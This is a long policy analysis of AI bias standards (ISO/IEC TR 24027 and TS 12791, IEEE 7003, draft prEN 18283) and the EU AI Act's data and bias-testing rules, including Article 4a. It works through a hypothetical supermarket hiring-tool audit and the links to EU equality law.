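National standards bodies have readily adopted TR 24027. CEN/CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) is the European edition, Singapore Standards' *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026) is an identical text, and India published a draft in 2025. TS 12791 also has a European edition, according to ISO/IEC (2024). A national body adopts a document by publishing it, which does not show that companies follow it, let alone that their decisions became fairer.

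To measure a standard's effect, researchers would have to compare disparities before and after organisations applied it, and compare those organisations with similar ones that did not. Companies that adopt a standard voluntarily are probably already more careful, so a simple comparison between users and non-users would overstate the standard's benefit. TS 12791 and IEEE 7003 have also been available for only about two years.

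Past failures give indirect evidence of how these requirements might help. DUO, the Dutch student grants agency, used its risk profile for eleven years without formally evaluating it. The requirement for a documented plan with criteria for new tests is meant to prevent this. Upstart and its monitor had already seen the results when they argued over how much accuracy a fairer credit model could lose. TS 12791 would have required Upstart to set its tolerances before seeing those results.

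Amsterdam's welfare pilot is the counterexample. The city tested its model and corrected the bias it found, but the pilot then produced a new bias. A sound procedure can reveal a problem in time to stop a project, as it did there, but it cannot guarantee that the problem can be fixed.

#### No numerical limits

TS 12791 requires organisations to set limits but sets none itself. Two companies can therefore use the same biased tool, choose different measures and both comply. Němeček and colleagues similarly argue that regulation is vague about what bias is, so developers must pick from many mathematical definitions. They add that most measures cover only one attribute at a time. TS 12791 does include combinations, such as older women, but for data sources only "where appropriate".

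The committee argues in TR 24027 that no definition of fairness would suit every system, because a use of age that is unacceptable in hiring can be essential in medicine. This is a good reason not to set one limit for all systems, but a weaker reason not to set one for a single use such as hiring, where American regulators have used the four-fifths rule since 1978 despite its faults. A general standard could at least require a minimum sample size or a margin of error, since neither depends on a definition of fairness.

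#### Value judgements in technical language

Whether to miss fewer suitable women if that means recommending more unsuitable ones is a moral and political question. TS 12791 describes this as a matter of "tolerances for functional correctness", which makes it sound like an engineering question. Similarly, TR 24027 lists a hiring tool that favours one gender, to make up for past under-representation, among the positive effects of bias. Many people would agree, but others would call such a tool discriminatory, and in some countries it would be illegal.

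ISO/IEC acknowledges that choices about treating bias involve values. TR 24027 describes a scholarship system in which an admissions officer wants awards spread across regions and a professor wants a particular student. It concludes that no design can satisfy everyone, so developers should be open about their priorities. TS 12791 goes further by requiring an organisation to put its reasons in writing and declare who took part. But the organisation itself decides who counts as a relevant stakeholder and has no duty to publish its reasons, so the applicants most affected may never see them.

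#### Who sits on the committees

Critics also argue that industry dominates standards committees. Drafting takes years, and experts usually depend on an employer to pay for their time and travel, which large companies can afford more easily than charities or groups representing older workers. The standards bodies respond that countries vote, not companies, and that governmental and non-governmental organisations can take part. Voting by country protects against one company writing the rules, but each country's vote still reflects the advice of its experts. The final draft of TS 12791 does not name the people who wrote it or their employers, although it requires organisations that use it to declare who took part in their decisions.

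#### The price of reading a standard

An online shop in Estonia sells ISO/IEC's technical report for €241.44. TS 12791 costs extra, and following it requires three other ISO/IEC documents, on AI terminology, data quality and test records, because parts of them count as its requirements. Standards bodies generally say that sales help pay for their work. The price is small for a bank, but it can deter a charity or a rejected applicant who wants to check whether an employer followed the rules. IEEE 7003 and SP 1270 are free, so such documents can be financed without a paywall.

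Charging for the text can also hinder public consultation. In September 2025, the Bureau of Indian Standards invited comments on adopting TR 24027 as an Indian standard. The draft, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*, left out the technical content and referred readers to the ISO/IEC original or to the bureau's staff.

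## The EU AI Act's data rules and its draft bias standard

ISO/IEC and IEEE publish voluntary procedures for treating bias. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, will make part of that work compulsory. From December 2027, a firm that develops software for uses such as hiring or lending must examine its data for bias. The Act does not define how much bias is too much, and the EU has asked its standards bodies to work out the technical detail.

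### Which systems count as high-risk

The duty applies to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. It is also high-risk if its developer intends it for a use listed in Annex III. These uses include filtering job applications, rating people's creditworthiness, assessing claims for public benefits, triaging emergency patients, identifying people from their faces at a distance and helping police estimate the risk of reoffending.

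Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, gives the Act's definitions. An AI system "infers" from its input how to generate an output. DUO's risk profile for Dutch students might not count as AI because it is a simple points system. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An employer that builds a hiring tool for itself is both a provider and a deployer.

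A provider can claim an exemption if its system has a listed use but poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts applications by date. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which rules out most tools that score individuals. In 2025, the European Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register these exemptions in a public database. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected. They warned that providers would be tempted to claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Lawmakers kept the registration duty but reduced the information that providers must enter.

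The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Lawmakers explained that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

Systems already on the market can avoid the duties for longer. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the duties until it changes the design significantly. This gives vendors a reason to launch early. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new records would count as a significant change.

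### What Article 10 requires of data

Article 10 of the Act covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. If a system does not learn from data, the article covers only the test data. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, sets out most of the article's text. The data must be relevant to the system's purpose and "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and gaps as possible. They must also suit the place, setting and groups of people the provider intends the system for. The Ohio Risk Assessment System, whose data came from a single state, would be hard to defend under this rule if a provider sold it for use elsewhere.

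The provider also needs procedures for managing its data. Several of the matters they must cover bear directly on bias:

- where the data came from and, for personal data, why somebody originally collected them
- how staff labelled, cleaned and combined the records
- what the provider assumes the data measure
- which biases the data may contain
- how the provider will detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
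- which gaps in the data would prevent compliance, and how to fill them

The rule on assumptions might have helped with the American health-care score, because its developer would have had to acknowledge the assumption that a patient's bills measured their need for care, and a reviewer could have questioned it. The provider must also pay particular attention to systems whose output influences their future input, such as fraud checks that supply the next model's training data.

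Article 10 requires a provider to look only for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

The article gives no figure for "sufficiently representative", and the phrase can mean different things. Suppose 2% of a tool's future users are over 60, and the provider tests it on 10,000 people, 200 of them over 60. The sample has the right proportions. But if 100 of the 200 are suitable for the job and the tool recommends 80 of them, the true recommendation rate for suitable people over 60 could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. A provider that wants to compare age groups precisely needs more older people in its test data than their share of future users would suggest.

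Grazioso and colleagues note that the AI Act also leaves the choice of measure to providers, standards bodies and, in the end, the interpretation of equality law.

### Why ethnicity data are a problem

To compare how a tool treats ethnic groups, a firm usually has to know which group each person belongs to. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the processing of special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, with some exceptions. One exception is explicit consent, but a job applicant may not feel free to refuse. A law can also permit the processing for reasons of substantial public interest if it includes suitable safeguards.

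Age and gender are not special categories, so an employer does not need an exception to process them. It still needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest, and may not keep more data than it needs. Employers often have this information already.

The AI Act originally dealt with the conflict in Article 10(5), which would have let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to find and correct bias. Regulation 2026/1744 replaced this with Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Providers can therefore already test for ethnic bias, more than a year before Article 10 requires them to.

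### The six conditions in Article 4a

Article 4a is an exception for cases where the use of special-category data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. A firm must meet all six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The firm limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
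3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the firm documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The firm records why it needed these data and why other data would not have worked.

The condition about other data means that a firm should consider tests that use such data before it asks people about their ethnicity. It could start with a paired name test, although that would miss bias linked to real differences between applicants. Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses, as American lenders do, may not avoid the rule, since the estimate is arguably ethnicity data too. Group totals are a better alternative where they exist. Statistics Netherlands supplied them for the audit of DUO, so the auditors did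 not need each student's background.

The ban on sharing makes it harder for vendors to test hiring software for bias. Most employers buy this software, so the vendor has the duty to examine it, but the employers hold the applications. An employer that gave the vendor a list of its applicants' ethnicities would appear to break the ban. It could instead run the test itself and send the vendor only the totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists who studied its welfare model. It is less clear whether an outside auditor who works on the employer's computers counts as another party.

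Deletion protects people's privacy but makes it harder to check whether a correction lasts. Amsterdam's reweighted model looked balanced on old applications but showed a different bias in the live pilot. A firm that had deleted its ethnicity data after the test on old applications would have to collect new data to discover the bias in the pilot.

### Who may test and who must

Article 4a also applies to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions, and the bias they look for must be the kind Article 10 covers. The paragraph about them "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias.

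From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias regardless of that statement. But an employer that buys a hiring tool does not have to test it for ethnic bias, and may prefer not to for fear of creating evidence against itself.

Regulation 2026/1744 justifies extending the permission on the grounds that bias can arise from what deployers do and in systems that are not on the high-risk list. Lawmakers give the example of software that scores applications for public permits and licences, which could shut some groups out of public services.

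Deployers have a particularly good reason to test, because a vendor cannot foresee every use of its product. A deployer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants may have a much larger gap between groups than the vendor found with a looser cut-off, and only the deployer has the records to check.

### An example: testing a hiring tool

A hypothetical supermarket chain builds software to recommend applicants for interviews and wants to test it on 2,000 recent applications. The chain is a provider, so Article 10 will apply to it. The application form records age and gender, so the chain can compare those groups under the ordinary data protection rules.

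For ethnicity, the chain first tests the tool on 1,000 pairs of invented applications with different names. The tool gives both applicants the same answer in almost every pair. But it also awards points for a diploma from a school in the country, which immigrants are less likely to have, and the name test cannot measure that effect. The chain records this as its reason for asking the 2,000 applicants to state their ethnic background on a separate form. Article 4a lets the chain process the answers but does not oblige anyone to give them, and 1,200 people reply. A small team links the replies to the tool's recommendations by code number.

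| Group | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1 |
| Women | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Under 40 | 1,200 | 360 | 30% | 1 |
| 40 or over | 800 | 220 | 27.5% | 0.92 |
| No minority background | 900 | 288 | 32% | 1 |
| Minority background | 300 | 66 | 22% | 0.69 |

The gap of 10 percentage points between ethnic groups is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 800 people who did not reply may differ from those who did. The chain removes the points for the diploma and runs the tool again on the same applications. The tool now recommends 279 of the 900 people without a minority background (31%) and 87 of the 300 with one (29%), an impact ratio of 0.94. With groups of this size, the true gap could be as large as 8 points, or the tool could slightly favour people with a minority background.

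The chain should also check combinations such as women over 40 with a minority background. If 60 of the 1,200 people fit that description and the tool recommends about a quarter of them, the result is weak evidence because it depends on only about 15 people.

The chain must now delete the ethnicity records, unless it can show that it has not finished correcting the bias. It can keep the totals, because they do not identify anyone, and keep using age and gender for monitoring as long as the ordinary rules allow. If it retrains the tool next year, it will have to ask new applicants about their ethnicity.

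Article 4a is only an exception to data protection law, so it would not allow the chain to set a lower cut-off for applicants from ethnic minorities, which could be direct discrimination. Removing the diploma avoids this problem because the change applies to everyone.

### What the data protection authorities wanted

The Commission's original proposal was looser than the law that Parliament and the member states passed. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, supported the extension in principle. The two authorities accepted that no list of high-risk systems can be complete and that undetected bias may do more harm than the processing needed to find it. But they feared abuse, because exceptions to the ban on processing special-category data are supposed to be narrow. The table compares their main requests with the final text.

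| Request in January 2026 | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permit processing only if "strictly necessary", where the proposal had "necessary" | Adopted for all providers and deployers |
| For systems that are not high-risk, require that the harm from bias be "sufficiently serious" | Not adopted in those words; the bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination |
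| Give examples of such systems | One example, software for permits and licences |
| Make clear whether these providers and deployers have a duty to test | They have no duty under Article 4a |

Enforcement is a bigger weakness than the missing threshold. A firm that collects data on people's ethnicity to study a trivial bias would struggle to show that this was strictly necessary. But the firm itself judges whether it meets the conditions, and an authority will normally see its written reasons only if it investigates. The EDPB and EDPS stress that data protection authorities are the main supervisors of this processing, so how well the safeguards work will depend on whether those authorities have the staff to check.

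### The draft standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the technical standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI has drafted one on bias (prEN 18283) and a companion on datasets (prEN 18284). The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

In November 2026, Germany's national standards body put the bias draft on sale as a draft standard. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in any data that developers use to build or assess a system, and bias from their design choices, such as the choice of algorithm. Like the ISO/IEC documents, it refers to "unwanted" bias, which here means bias that the provider and deployer did not specify. It may therefore have the same difficulty with deliberate discrimination, although the scope adds "in the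 context of the AI Act", which might limit this.

The requirements are not freely available. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to publish, notes that all ongoing standards projects are confidential. Davenport, who led the working group, described the contents as they stood in June 2025, and the published draft may differ. There were chapters on how bias appears, how to manage it, how to assess it, how to reduce it in raw data and in labels, and how to reduce the impact of bias that remains in the data. The section on measures of bias still carried the note "help welcomed", which suggests that the committee had not settled the hardest question, how to measure bias.

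The companion draft covers a dataset from planning and collection to maintenance and retirement. ETUC reports that it defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct, almost the same terms as in Article 10. In Davenport's outline, the draft referred to the bias standard for methods of removing bias. The dataset standard would help the supermarket chain check whether its 2,000 applications resembled future ones, and the bias standard would help it compare how the tool treated each group.

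Neither outline covered the permission to use special-category data. Davenport explained that the permission is conditional and not a requirement, and that the committee lacked the knowledge to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". A firm that follows both standards may therefore still have to work out for itself whether it can lawfully collect ethnicity data.

#### Will they be ready in time?

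The committee reviewed both drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026. It hoped to send them to the Commission by 15 June, before opening them to public comment and a vote by national bodies, a stage called the enquiry. The enquiry for another AI Act standard, on quality management, lasted about 12 weeks, according to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. If the bias draft follows the same schedule, voting will end in early 2027.

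The quality-management draft failed its first vote and received 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité now lists it separately from the standards still under development, which include the bias draft, prEN 18283. A failed vote on the bias draft would delay it but need not prevent publication before December 2027.

CEN and CENELEC have also introduced a temporary measure to speed up their late AI standards. A formal vote normally follows the enquiry, but they can now publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If they use this measure for the bias standard, an equality organisation could point out a serious flaw and firms could still rely on the flawed version until a new one appears.

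### What a presumption of conformity means

A European standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains special legal effect only after the Commission checks it against the AI Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then assume that a firm following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

A vendor of hiring software that follows a cited standard when checking its data for bias is presumed to comply with Article 10, and can rely on that presumption if an authority asks questions. A vendor may lawfully use its own method instead, but must then show that the method satisfies Article 10. Following prEN 18283 does not yet give a vendor the presumption, because it is still a draft. ISO/IEC TS 12791 does not give it either, even though it has a European edition.

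The presumption is especially important for systems in Annex III, because most providers will assess their own compliance. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may require outside assessment. For a hiring tool, the standard could be the main test anyone applies before the tool goes into service.

### Should standards bodies decide?

The details of a bias standard can determine who gets a job or a loan. A firm will build a different tool if the standard recommends equal selection rates than if it recommends equal precision. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the AI Act leaves such choices to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical. The committee writing the standard can make these choices itself, though it arguably lacks the democratic authority, or it can look for a consensus between interests that may be impossible to reconcile. Davis and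 Schmidt also fear that a standard for every kind of AI will be too vague to help or too rigid to suit different uses.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the standards work. It wants the standards committee to publish its minutes and name its experts' employers. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights.

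The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it keeps control of the result. It decides what to request, and seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short. Parliament or a member state can also object after citation, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation. EU product law has left technical detail to standards since 1985.

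Davis and Schmidt acknowledge advantages too. Standards bodies can react faster than legislators, and a common method gives firms legal certainty. A European committee can also start from EU fundamental rights, whereas ISO needs agreement between countries with different values. The researchers concede that criticising the arrangement is easier than finding an alternative within the Act.

The Commission's reply deals better with accountability than with transparency. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, thanked the Commission for clarifying its role but said that important issues remained, in a letter of 30 April 2026 titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights, yet the public cannot read the committee's agendas and minutes. The EU's Court of Justice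 ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but it has not decided whether this extends to documents from the drafting process.

The Commission checks whether a standard fulfils the AI Act, but says it may not interfere with the technical content beyond that. Since the Act names no measure of bias, standards based on incompatible measures could pass this check. The committee should therefore at least publish its reasons for preferring one measure, or for leaving the choice to providers. A good standard could still settle many questions that need no political mandate, such as how to document labels or calculate a margin of error.

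### How the rules relate to equality law

The AI Act regulates how a firm develops and uses a system, while EU equality law concerns the system's effects on people. A court hearing an indirect discrimination claim has to judge how serious the disadvantage is and whether the practice is justified. There is no fixed ratio that a system has to reach, and a presumption of conformity with the AI Act does not settle either question.

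Suppose the supermarket chain had kept the points for a domestic diploma. It could have defended the tool by comparing applicants with the same qualification:

| | No minority background | Minority background |
|---|---|---|
| With the diploma | 259 of 700 recommended (37%) | 37 of 100 recommended (37%) |
| Without it | 29 of 200 recommended (14.5%) | 29 of 200 recommended (14.5%) |
| All applicants | 288 of 900 recommended (32%) | 66 of 300 recommended (22%) |

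The tool treats both groups alike within each diploma row. Grazioso and colleagues warn that such a comparison can hide a disparity if the qualification is a proxy for ethnicity. Whether it is fair to compare people with the same diploma depends on whether the job requires one, which is a legal and practical question, not a statistical one.

The chain might argue that the diploma shows an applicant can read safety instructions. A judge could reply that a short reading test would show this directly and exclude fewer people from ethnic minorities. The chain could then lose even if it had documented its data, examined them for bias and followed a harmonised standard in full.

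The chain's paperwork could help either side. Records showing that it had tried a reading test, and that the test failed to prevent accidents, would support its claim that the diploma was necessary. Records showing that managers knew about the gap and kept the diploma for convenience would help the applicant. The chain would probably have deleted the individual ethnicity data by then, so the totals in its test report might be the best evidence available.

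Equality law also protects the three attributes to different degrees. EU directives ban discrimination by ethnicity and gender in employment and in access to goods and services, but they ban age discrimination only in employment and training, where employers can justify some direct age discrimination, for instance to help young people into work. A lender whose model disadvantages older borrowers might therefore not break any EU equality directive, though national law may forbid it. Article 10 could still require the model's provider to examine the bias, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits age discrimination.

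Equality law applies to some systems that the AI Act may not cover. The Dutch cabinet accepted that DUO had discriminated indirectly with its points system, and equality law would have applied whether or not that system counted as AI. A breach of Article 10 also does not prove discrimination, since a firm can keep poor records and still treat every group alike.

The AI Act can help provide evidence for discrimination claims. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request a high-risk system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay. A rejected applicant has no such right, but a national equality body with this power could request the files. The applicants suing Workday in California have no equivalent way to get the company's bias tests, which a judge has ruled privileged.
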